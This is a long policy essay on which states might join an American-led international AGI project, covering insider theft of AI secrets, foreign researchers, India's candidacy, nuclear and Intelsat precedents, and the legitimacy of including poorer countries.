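The deemed-export rule would not have stopped Ding, because he had become a permanent resident in 2021, before the uploads began. Closer monitoring of file copying might have stopped him. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a note-taking program and converted the notes to PDF files before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. An AGI project would need controls that catch this kind of copying by anyone, because a short prison sentence might not deter someone who could become very rich abroad.

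### A ban by the home state

MacAskill lists threats that allies could use to win a share of control, including a ban on their citizens working for American AI projects. The United States took a similar measure in October 2022, when it barred Americans anywhere in the world from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

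The American ban worked quickly because the people it affected wanted to remain American and feared prosecution. Few other governments have as much power over their citizens abroad, so a ban by another government would mostly stop people who had not yet left. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

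A ban would also hurt the government that imposed it. Its best researchers might leave before the ban took effect, and those who stayed would miss the chance to learn from the leading project. The threat of a ban would be strongest if several allies made it together.

### Whether recruits would trust the project

A project that only the United States controls could struggle to recruit. MacAskill suggests that researchers from other countries might become increasingly nervous about helping to build AGI if doing so would leave the United States wholly dominant. He thinks an international project would also appeal more to the best American researchers and make them more willing to put up with strict security.

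One precedent is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos on the British team. He joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and left in late 1944 after learning that it had no serious bomb programme. Poland's lack of any say in the project does not seem to have been his reason for leaving, and hardly anyone followed him.

Most Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed despite much more direct reasons to leave than their home country's exclusion from a coalition. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Yet 87 of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced stayed. Pay, colleagues and access to chips probably matter more to most researchers than whether their home country has a vote in the coalition. This evidence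 comes from ordinary companies and universities, though, and a government project to build the most powerful technology in the world might test people's loyalties more.

The June order may have damaged that trust more than the lack of a vote did. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British think tank RUSI, argues that the order showed allied users they could lose a frontier model overnight. A foreign researcher deciding whether to move to California must now consider that the government could end the job just as suddenly. The United States could reassure recruits without admitting any new state by promising that those who pass vetting will keep their access whatever happens between governments.

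### If AI systems do the research

Recruiting foreign talent would help less if AI systems did most of the research. MacAskill considers a scenario in which algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, which no human workforce could plausibly achieve alone.

Suppose a project employs 1,000 researchers, 300 of them foreign. Losing those 300 would cut its research workforce by 30 per cent. If AI systems did as much work as another 9,000 researchers, the same loss would cut the project's research capacity by only 3 per cent, assuming that people and AI systems are interchangeable. But if progress still depended on a few people who chose the experiments and judged whether the systems could be trusted, losing ten of them might hurt the project more than losing 300 researchers would today.

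A smaller staff would be easier to vet, but each member could do more damage, because anyone who stole the weights of an AI that does research would have a copy of most of the project's workforce.

Researchers' home governments would lose bargaining power once AI systems could do most of the research, because a project that barely needs their citizens would have little reason to fear losing them. Until then, competition for people who can build such systems makes foreign researchers especially valuable. A state that wants a seat in the coalition in return for its scientists has to ask during that period, and it will need to explain why the United States should grant a seat to get people it can already hire.

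## India as a nonaligned candidate

India is a democracy of more than 1.4 billion people and a rival of China, but it has no military alliance with the United States and does not want one. Indian officials call their policy strategic autonomy, which means judging each dispute separately and avoiding commitments that would oblige India to take another country's side. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, and Israel relies on American weapons. India buys weapons from Russia, France and Israel as well as the United States, so Washington has less leverage over it.

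### What India offers and what it lacks

India supplies about 20 per cent of the world's chip designers, according to *With Pax Silica, India gets a seat at the table* (2026), an opinion article in The Indian Express. Many work in the Indian offices of American companies, so the coalition already benefits from much of their work, as it does from the work of Israel's engineers. Most of India's best AI researchers have gone abroad.

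India's market is harder to replace. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. *Pax Silica membership positions India at the heart* (Singal, 2026) quotes a consultant who argues that if India adopts American technology, rival systems are less likely to dominate in poorer countries. The Indian government also claims to speak for those countries, so admitting India could lend the coalition some legitimacy.

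American companies are already building data centres in India. In late 2025 Google promised $15 billion for a site in Visakhapatnam, Microsoft $17.5 billion for AI and cloud services, and Amazon $35 billion across all its Indian businesses by 2030. All three made these promises before India joined Pax Silica.

India has no leading-edge chip plant. The Indian conglomerate Tata is working with a Taiwanese partner to build the country's first large commercial chip plant, designed for 28-nanometre and older processes. TSMC began making 28-nanometre chips in 2011. India also has little computing power of its own. In February 2026 a government programme offered Indian researchers and companies about 38,000 AI processors at subsidised prices, with another 20,000 planned. The first phase of Stargate UAE could hold nearly 100,000. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari 2026), a commentary for the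 think tank Carnegie India, calls computing power the main bottleneck and notes that India's processors come from Nvidia and Google.

India refines less than 2 per cent of the critical minerals it uses, according to India's World's *India Joins Pax Silica*, although the State Department praised India's refining capacity when the country signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Bhandari finds India stronger in electrical equipment, since Indian firms are among the ten largest suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear that data centres use. But other countries make these too, so India does not control a chokepoint.

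### Strategic autonomy in practice

Russia supplied less than 1 per cent of India's oil before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its share later rose to nearly 40 per cent as Indian refiners bought cargoes Europe no longer wanted, according to NDTV's *India's Russian Oil Imports Fall By A Third*. In February 2026 India agreed to stop buying Russian oil in return for lower American tariffs. Then the war with Iran cut supplies from the Gulf, and Washington temporarily waived some of its sanctions on Russian oil. From January to October India imported 1.87 million barrels of Russian oil a day, 38 per cent of its total oil imports, and was heading for a record year, according to Business Standard's *India, China set for record Russian oil imports in 2026* (2026).

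Indian imports of Russian oil fell from 2.8 million barrels a day in July to about 1.65 million by November. Business Standard's *India cuts Russian oil imports as refiners diversify crude oil sourcing* attributes the decline mainly to smaller discounts, higher freight costs and recovering Gulf supplies. India seems to have treated its February promise as binding only while it could buy oil elsewhere, though the American waivers make it hard to call this a betrayal.

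India's dependence on Russian weapons is shrinking. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute calculates that Russia's share of Indian arms imports fell from 72 per cent in 2010–14 to 36 per cent in 2020–24. Russia was still the largest supplier, and India's forces will need Russian spare parts for many years. In 2018 India ordered the S-400 air-defence system. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying the same system. A 2017 American law also calls for sanctions on major buyers of Russian weapons. The United States applied it to Turkey's arms-buying agency but never to India. India was not in the F-35 programme, and the United States wanted it as a partner against China.

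In September 2026 India hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Iran. Xi Jinping made his first visit to India in seven years. But India declined to endorse either China's plan for a "Greater BRICS" or Russia's portrayal of the group as the engine of a new world order, according to Republic World's *Consensus, Xi-Putin Presence, Message to US* (2026).

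Two months later Prime Minister Narendra Modi met the leaders of the other Quad countries, the United States, Japan and Australia, in Manila. Xi regards the Quad as an effort to encircle China. The four leaders opposed coercion without naming China and agreed to fly their maritime patrol aircraft together in an exercise in March 2027 (Hindustan Times, *Quad leaders unveil initiatives to boost Indo-Pacific trade, connectivity; oppose coercion*). They also backed an "AI Accelerator" to coordinate and fund access to trusted AI in the region (ETV Bharat, *Quad Leaders Reaffirm Commitment To Free, Open Indo-Pacific*, 2026).

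India has been tougher on Chinese companies than many American allies have been. In 2020, the year a border clash killed 20 Indian soldiers, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps and began requiring government approval for all Chinese investment. It left Huawei out of its 5G trials the next year. If India kept Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, Bhandari expects it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei. Indian companies might still prefer cheap Chinese hardware.

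### From the middle group to San Francisco

The Diffusion Rule put India in the middle group in January 2025. This was a step back for India, which had had easier licensing for many sensitive American goods since 2018. That same week, the Commerce Department took three Indian nuclear organisations off its trade blacklist. The United States and India had also worked together on chips, AI and defence technology since 2023 under an agreement called iCET. President Trump and Prime Minister Modi replaced it with a similar agreement, TRUST, in February 2025.

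The relationship nearly collapsed that summer. In August, after trade talks failed, Washington imposed a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods, then added another 25 per cent as a penalty for buying Russian oil. When the State Department launched Pax Silica in December, India was not included. Swain, in *Why India has no place in the 'Pax Silica' order*, blamed a lack of trust more than of technical ability. He argued that the United States wanted partners that would cooperate "without constant hedging". His article appeared in National Herald, a newspaper linked to the opposition Congress party.

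India joined ten weeks later without giving up its ties to Russia or China, so hedging alone cannot have kept it out. The trade dispute, however, had eased. The American ambassador announced in January that India would be invited, and on 2 February the two governments agreed to cut the tariff to 18 per cent. India said it would buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including AI processors, according to Prothom Alo's *US, India unveil interim trade framework, move closer to broad pact*. India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 20 February. That same day, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the deal was meant to reduce.

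According to Bhandari, India also signed because the Pax Silica declaration raised the prospect of access to the full range of AI technology. For a country short of computing power, this was a complete reversal of the Diffusion Rule. The declaration is mostly about AI, although Indian newspapers had described Pax Silica as a semiconductor club, and that focus also explains why India signed at its own AI summit.

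Bhandari still expects India to guard against relying too heavily on the United States, and he advises Washington to promise that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology India has adopted. India, for its part, agreed in the trade deal to set rules of origin, which would make it harder to pass off Chinese goods as Indian. Bhandari thinks this will help India look trustworthy.

In November India and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories want to draw up a joint list of critical technologies to protect, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026). India can easily accept such a list, but it would find it much harder to sign a list of hostile buyers that included Russia. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests judging the agreement by whether it changes partners' access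 to chips, minerals and energy. The early evidence is mixed. The day after the signing, Washington tightened chip licensing for five countries, and India was not among them. But ten days after the signing, American trade officials proposed new tariffs of up to 25 per cent on Indian goods, or 17 per cent if the two countries reach a trade agreement, according to Business Standard's *India-US trade deal* (2026).

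### The nuclear exemption of 2008

The United States once brought India into a technology club whose rules had kept it out. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later barred most sales to countries that did not accept international inspection of all their nuclear sites. India refused such inspections. It had also rejected the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five states as nuclear-armed and requires all other members to give up nuclear weapons. India tested again in 1998.

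In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civil nuclear trade. Congress changed American law in 2006, and the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an inspection agreement in August 2008. The 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group then had to agree unanimously. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, wanting trade to end automatically if India tested another weapon. They gave way on 6 September under heavy American pressure, after India publicly repeated its promise not to test.

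| Subject | What India conceded | What India kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Inspections at 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction | Eight reactors and its fast-breeder programme closed to inspectors |
| Weapons | A continued voluntary halt to testing | Its arsenal, and the freedom to make more material for bombs |
| Exports | Controls that match the suppliers' rules | The right to buy from any willing supplier |
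| Future reactors | Inspections at those it calls civilian | The right to decide which ones those are |

Critics in the United States and elsewhere predicted that imported uranium would let India use its own scarce supply for bombs. They also expected other countries to ask for the same treatment and Pakistan to respond by building more weapons.

Some of this happened. India's arsenal grew from about 60 or 70 warheads in 2009 to about 180 in early 2025, by the Stockholm institute's estimates. Pakistan's grew from about 60 to 170 without any exemption, so it is hard to say how much the deal contributed. China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an older contract allowed it. From 2009 Pakistan also blocked talks on a treaty to stop production of bomb material, citing India's exemption as a reason. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived, no other country outside it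 has won a similar exemption, and India has not tested a weapon since 1998.

The supporters were too optimistic about trade. India bought uranium from several countries and Russia kept building reactors there, but in 2010 the Indian parliament passed a law that could make suppliers pay for accidents. It did so partly because many Indians remembered the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands. When India relaxed the law in December 2025, no American company had started building a reactor there.

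India received the benefits of nuclear trade without joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied in 2016, and China has blocked it ever since, insisting that members sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India joined the other three multilateral export-control groups between 2016 and 2018, which gives it a better formal record than the UAE, a member of none of the four.

Under an AI version of this bargain, India would open certain data centres to inspectors and receive the coalition's chips for them, while keeping its military computers closed. There would be less risk of these imports freeing domestic supplies for military use, because India does not make advanced AI chips. Inspection would be harder, however, because an inspector can weigh nuclear fuel but cannot tell what a chip has been computing by looking at it.

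The coalition should avoid giving India a permanent exemption. The Nuclear Suppliers Group would need unanimity to withdraw the one it gave India, so a single friendly government could protect it. A licence that had to be renewed every few years would give the coalition more influence over how India behaved afterwards.

### Whether technology would leak to Russia

The United States and India have shared defence technology long enough to provide some evidence about leaks. They signed an agreement on protecting military information in 2002, and others on logistics in 2016, secure communications in 2018 and mapping data in 2020. Washington released equipment gradually as India signed these agreements. Boeing delivered India's first P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft with commercial radios because India had not yet accepted the terms for American encrypted ones.

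No case of India passing American military technology to Russia has come to light. In the best-known accusation of a leak, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in 2017 that India had let American officers inspect a nuclear-powered submarine it was leasing from Russia. India's navy chief denied it. India has strong reasons to keep each supplier's secrets from the other, since it would lose access to both if either stopped trusting it. Still, a successful leak might never become public, and the United States has mostly withheld its most sensitive equipment from India.

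The record for commercial technology is worse. In October 2024 Bloomberg found trade records showing that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had sent 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August. Each server of that model can hold eight AI processors, so the shipments could have held nearly 8,900. That is almost a fifth of the number the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-group country import over three years under ordinary licences.

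Washington sanctioned Shreya and more than a dozen other Indian companies later that month. India's foreign ministry replied that, to its understanding, the companies had not broken Indian law. India enforces only sanctions approved by the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Japan treated Toshiba Machine's sales as a crime, but India saw no offence by the companies Washington sanctioned. India could fix this by making it illegal to re-export chips without the original supplier's permission. The coalition should insist on such a law before sending India large numbers of chips, whether or not India becomes a member.

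### A founder that abstains

India avoids choosing sides in other countries' wars. It abstained when the United Nations General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022. In 1991 its government let American military aircraft refuel in India during the Gulf War, then stopped after an outcry at home. Its 2016 logistics agreement with the United States lets India decide on each request separately, so the agreement does not guarantee support in a future war. If China blockaded Taiwan, India might help quietly, but the coalition could not rely on that help.

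If India became the tenth founder under Forethought's rules and abstained from a major decision, any three of the other founders could block it, instead of the usual four. Counting only the votes cast would solve this problem for ordinary disputes, but not for decrypting the weights, because an abstaining founder would presumably withhold its part of the key.

India's independence could also be an advantage, because the founders are supposed to restrain the United States. Japan or South Korea might hesitate to vote against the country that defends them. India refused for years to open its farm markets on American terms, even when its goods faced 50 per cent tariffs. It would probably reject a dangerous American proposal more readily than most of the founders MacAskill suggests, though it might also reject a good one.

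### Objections in New Delhi

Many Indians doubt that the United States is a reliable supplier. In the late 1980s Washington refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted and offered a weaker one for weather forecasting. India responded by building its own machine, which it completed in 1991. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models cut off Indians too. At the BRICS summit that September, Modi warned against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" (Dash, *BRICS Summit 2026*, 2026). He did not name a country, and the phrase fits China's mineral restrictions as well as American chip controls.

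The trade dispute has strengthened these doubts. Ajay Srivastava, founder of an Indian trade think tank, complained that Washington had exchanged relief from illegal tariffs for permanent access to the Indian market, according to Telegraph India's *Modi government touts give-&-take tariff deal, defends opening up of India's economy*. Two weeks later, the US Supreme Court ruled that the tariffs were illegal.

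An executive quoted by Singal expects Pax Silica to require India to follow Western export controls and screen investment, which could harm its relations with Russia and China. The declaration requires neither, but an AGI treaty would probably require both. India's World warns that without real technology transfer, India might get only low-end work such as packaging and assembly, and replace one dependence with another.

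The founders' special rights in Forethought's plan would revive an old grievance for India, which rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty for dividing the world in much the same way. India might stay out, build what it could and wait for another exemption.

### Objections in Washington

Americans have objections to admitting India beyond the obvious ones, its Russian weapons and its neutrality. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Indian intelligence officer with directing a plot to kill a Sikh activist, an American citizen, in New York. India said such killings were not government policy. The case would make it harder for American agencies to accept Indian security clearances.

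India's record on surveillance is poor for a democracy. In 2021 journalists and opposition politicians appeared on a leaked list of possible targets of the Pegasus spyware. A committee appointed by India's Supreme Court found malicious software on five of the 29 phones it examined but could not establish that it was Pegasus. The committee said the government had not cooperated. But India's voters can still punish a government. In the 2024 election Modi's party lost its majority and had to rely on smaller partners.

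The practical objection is that India's membership would bring the coalition little it cannot already get. American companies can already hire India's engineers, sell to its consumers and lease its land. Refusing India a founding seat would not push it towards Beijing either, given the two countries' border dispute and China's shortage of AI chips to export. India would more likely buy what it could from everyone, as it does now with oil and weapons.

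Ordinary membership would suit both sides better than a founding seat. India could buy shares and get a place on Forethought's board of governors without holding part of the weights or a kill switch. In a $1 trillion project, that place would cost more than $10 billion, which is more than eight times the five-year budget of about $1.2 billion India approved for its national AI programme in 2024. Many Indian voters would ask why the money should go to an American-led project when India is still short of chips.

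## Whether including poorer states would make the project more legitimate

India can offer an AI coalition engineers and a huge market. Most poorer states have much less to offer, so the main argument for admitting them is that AGI would change their citizens' lives whether or not they agreed to it. The nine founders in Forethought's plan have about 760 million inhabitants, or 9 per cent of the world's population, which is fewer people than were registered to vote in India's 2024 election.

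### Legitimacy, votes and good results

Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses. In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, an institution is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it actually has that right. A coalition that wants other states to follow its rules willingly needs them to believe it has this right. Their belief would not give it the right, since propaganda can persuade people that an institution has a right it lacks.

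A vote doesn't guarantee legitimacy and isn't always needed for it. A small shareholder who loses every vote may reasonably think the company is rigged, while a defendant may accept the judge's right to give a verdict without having any say in it. Good results aren't enough either, since a colonial government that built hospitals still had no right to rule. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from people's part in decisions, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. A project that shared its profits with poorer states but kept them out of its decisions would rely entirely on output legitimacy.

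In 2006 Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a test for international institutions that is less demanding than world democracy, which they thought was out of reach for now. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, follow its own rules and not be clearly worse than a feasible alternative. It should also reveal enough information for outsiders to challenge it. MacAskill could argue that his plan is better than the most likely alternative, in which the United States dominates AGI alone. His plan does worse on consent, because India, Brazil and Ghana are also democracies and would have no part in founding the project.

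### The Toda Peace Institute's critique

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) criticises the coalition that Amodei proposed in June. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, and many developing countries have overstretched health systems and weak cyber defences. Ryan argues that managing such risks requires verification wherever the risks are. It also requires legitimacy, which he thinks depends on those expected to comply having helped shape the rules. He points out that Amodei mentions developing countries only once in his essay, as recipients of benefits.

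Verification is a weaker reason to include poorer states than Ryan suggests. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so inspecting the biggest training runs mostly means inspecting those two countries. Poorer states matter more for detecting misuse, because a criminal can use a stolen or freely available model anywhere, and an engineered disease might first appear in a country with few laboratories.

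Ryan's model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, which cover rivals as well as friends. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, so governments will evidently accept unequal rules if they get something in return, in this case access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. But the treaty also supports Ryan's point about writing the rules, since Mexico, Nigeria and other states without nuclear weapons helped negotiate it.

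He proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification and that a body broader than any single coalition have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. He admits that such efforts can fail, noting that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work on it.

The US government is no keener now. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes "the rejection of global governance" as a theme of the American speech at the summit. In June Helberg said that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The White House would probably also be sceptical of an AGI project in which nine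 governments voted, so this is an objection to MacAskill's plan as well as Ryan's.

### Starting small and letting others in

Amodei hopes the coalition will eventually include the whole world, which partly answers Ryan. But countries that joined later would have to meet standards the first members wrote, and a government that signs because it cannot get chips any other way has hardly consented to the rules.

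MacAskill says only that a small founding group may be the one feasible way to get meaningful international control of AGI. Forethought's paper on world government goes further, arguing that the long-term gains from including everyone may be quite small. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. Counting this way is sensible if the aim is a variety of moral views, but it is a poor measure of legitimacy, because each of the other seven billion people would be just as subject to the project's decisions.

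Forethought also warns that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. Giving every country an equal vote would also be unfair, because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. These are good arguments against giving all countries equal power, but weak ones against giving poorer democracies a minority of the votes.

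### How Intelsat opened up

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, started small and later admitted most of the world. Within a month of the American law that began the project in August 1962, the US government had decided to keep developing countries and the UN out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays in the UN and that developing countries would demand one vote per nation. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964, and permanent ones replaced them in 1973, as Forethought recounts.

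| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40% |
| Later members | No more than 17% of the votes between them | Votes according to use |
| One country, one vote | Nowhere | In an assembly of governments |
| Daily management | An American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition |

By the late 1990s the American share of Intelsat had fallen to about a fifth. ITSO, the intergovernmental body that remained after Intelsat was privatised, has 149 member states (ITSO 2025).

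Broad membership did not give poorer states lasting control of Intelsat. Competition in rich countries forced it to lower its prices there, and its rules against price discrimination required it to offer the same cuts to developing countries. Rich members then lost interest in keeping the organisation public, and it became a private company in 2001, which the satellite operator SES bought in 2025. ITSO, the remaining intergovernmental body, still checks that the company meets its public-service obligations but no longer runs the satellites.

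The United States gave up its majority partly because it had promised to. The interim agreements required negotiations on permanent rules that would be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union. American officials also expected their technological lead to shrink, so they accepted less influence later in exchange for control at the start. Developing countries also had some leverage, because a global network needed ground stations on their territory and radio frequencies allocated by a body in which every nation had one vote.

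An AGI project would need much less from poorer states. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead grows. MacAskill's deadline for permanent rules, up to five years after AGI exists, could therefore come when outsiders have the least to bargain with. If the founders mean to share power eventually, they should set out in the first treaty how their own votes will later be limited.

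### A tenth of the equity for everyone

Forethought's plan would give poorer states a share of the equity from the start. It reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided according to population.

The table assumes that all 193 UN members qualify, including the founders, and that the world has 8.2 billion people, 1.46 billion of them in India. The last two columns are for a hypothetical year in which the project pays out $1 trillion in profits.

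| State | From the equal half | From the population half | Total equity | Payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | 0.026% | 0.001% | 0.027% | $265 million | $265 |
| 50 million people | 0.026% | 0.030% | 0.056% | $564 million | $11 |
| India | 0.026% | 0.890% | 0.916% | $9.2 billion | $6 |

The half of the reserve that is divided equally among countries makes an enormous difference to a tiny state and almost none to India. The American share of the profits would come to about $1,500 per person, although the United States would have paid some $578 billion for it in a $1 trillion project. If China were not in good standing, India's equity would rise to about 1.1 per cent. India still would not get a seat on the board of governors, because MacAskill's plan gives seats to countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment, and countries receive equity from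 the reserve without investing.

These payments would also be less secure than they look. Under the draft treaty, the members decide which non-members are in good standing, and they can amend the treaty. A non-member could therefore lose the payments through a vote it had no part in. It would have even less influence over whether the project released a model that could help someone design a pathogen. A state with few hospitals might care more about that decision than about $11 a person.

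If each country's reserved shares were turned into votes, a state of 50 million people would have 0.056 votes out of 100, which would almost never decide an outcome. Pooled votes would be more useful. Africa's 54 states have about 1.55 billion people, so together they would hold 2.3 votes, more than the average of 1.9 for the founders other than the United States.

Intelsat's 1973 rules let five or more small members from the same region share a seat on the board, however little they had invested. An AGI treaty could do the same for holders of reserved shares and require their consent to any change in the reserve. Poorer states would then have a guaranteed income and some say in decisions, but no single one of them would hold part of the model weights.

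### What poorer governments have asked for

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, and invited all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group in the consultations beforehand to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building means acquiring the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first.

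The UN's new scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all five UN regions, presented its first report at the Geneva meeting. The panel concluded that countries are divided by their capacity to influence AI's development as well as by their access to the technology. It deliberately made no policy recommendations, and the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027. Even so, more than one participant in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called the Geneva meeting the first real chance for governments in poorer regions to shape global AI policy.

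Individual governments have made more concrete requests. In September 2026 Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on AI skills, research and public services. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wanted cooperation built on "co-creation, trust, safety by design, local capability", according to The Standard's *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*. He also wanted research on African priorities. In 2025, dozens of African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund for the continent.

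Kazakhstan hopes for investment in data centres and mineral processing, training for engineers, and access to advanced models, open and closed, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership*. Brazil has focused more on who makes the rules. As host of the 2025 BRICS summit, it secured a joint statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance.

The United States has responded with the AI Opportunity Statement, which it and 34 other governments signed at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026. The full text, which Japan's foreign ministry published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, covers much of what Kazakhstan wants. Its signatories intend to expand access to computing power, do joint research and help investment cross borders. They also support "pro-innovation" regulation and plan to explore exporting their AI technology together. But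 the statement doesn't create a fund or institution, or give anyone a vote.

Several Latin American countries, including Chile, El Salvador and Panama, joined Pax Silica itself around the same time. Morocco joined the looser AI partnership in October, according to *Morocco Joins US-Led AI Opportunity Partnership Amid Washington-Beijing Tech Rivalry* (Faouzi, 2026).

Almost no poorer states take part when the subject is protecting technology. India is the only one of the ten original signatories of the San Francisco Declaration that is not a high-income country. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission as the next expected signatories.

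These requests are mostly for money, training and working technology, all of which a coalition could supply without admitting anyone. They don't rule out that poorer governments also want votes in an AGI project, because nobody has offered them any.

### Seats without influence

A few seats for poorer countries could make the project look more legitimate than it is. The founders could point to an African governor on the board while making every important decision without African votes. Few poor states could buy more influence, because each percentage point of equity in a $1 trillion project would cost about $11 billion.

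A seat is more than a token if its holder can sometimes change the result. A bloc with 2.3 votes rarely could, unless the treaty also required a majority of the regional blocs to approve a few kinds of decisions that directly affect outsiders, such as striking a country off the good-standing list. The United States would give up less to the blocs than it gives the founders under MacAskill's plan, because the blocs would have no say over the choice of developer or the daily running of the project.

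This arrangement would only partly satisfy Ryan. Poorer states would still be joining a project that others had designed, so the founders should consult them on the draft treaty before signing it.

### Slower decisions and undemocratic members

Helberg has promised that Pax Silica will not be "another international bureaucracy", according to Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit*. He has reason to worry that more members would slow the project. Intelsat's interim agreements were signed two years after the American law, while the permanent ones, negotiated among more states, took four years from the opening conference to entry into force. But Intelsat kept launching satellites under the interim rules during those negotiations. An AGI project could likewise start work with its founders, as long as the treaty set a date for the regional seats.

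Autocracies are harder to deal with, because a vote cast by an unelected ruler does little to show that his subjects accept the project. Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE all signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). MacAskill's test of good standing does not help, because it depends on whether a government has trained forbidden models or attacked members, not on how that government was chosen.

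The treaty could set separate rules for money and votes. Any country in good standing could receive its share of the profits, since people in a dictatorship need the income at least as much as anyone. Where a government might steal the money, the project could pay citizens directly, as Togo did in 2020 when it sent emergency cash to mobile phones. Only elected governments would vote in the regional blocs. Many poorer countries would qualify, though judging whether their elections were fair would cause bitter arguments.

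### Votes that a rival could buy

Governments, including the United States, pay for influence in international bodies. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when the country held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council. China could offer loans or cheap data centres to the states that voted on behalf of a regional bloc.

Weighted voting limits what such payments could achieve. If the reserved shares carried votes, all the countries outside the founding group would together hold 9.3 of the 100 votes. A rival that bought all of those votes would still be far short of the third needed to block a major decision. A rule requiring the regional blocs' consent would be more vulnerable, which is another reason to require it for only a few decisions. A bribed governor could also pass on confidential plans, so the regional seats should not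 include access to the project's security arrangements.

China is already recruiting the countries the coalition might leave out. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. They included Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In the 1970s the Soviet rival to Intelsat stayed small because Intelsat already had a working global network that developing countries could join. A bribe from Beijing would be less tempting to a country of 50 million if taking it put at risk a share of the coalition's profits worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year.
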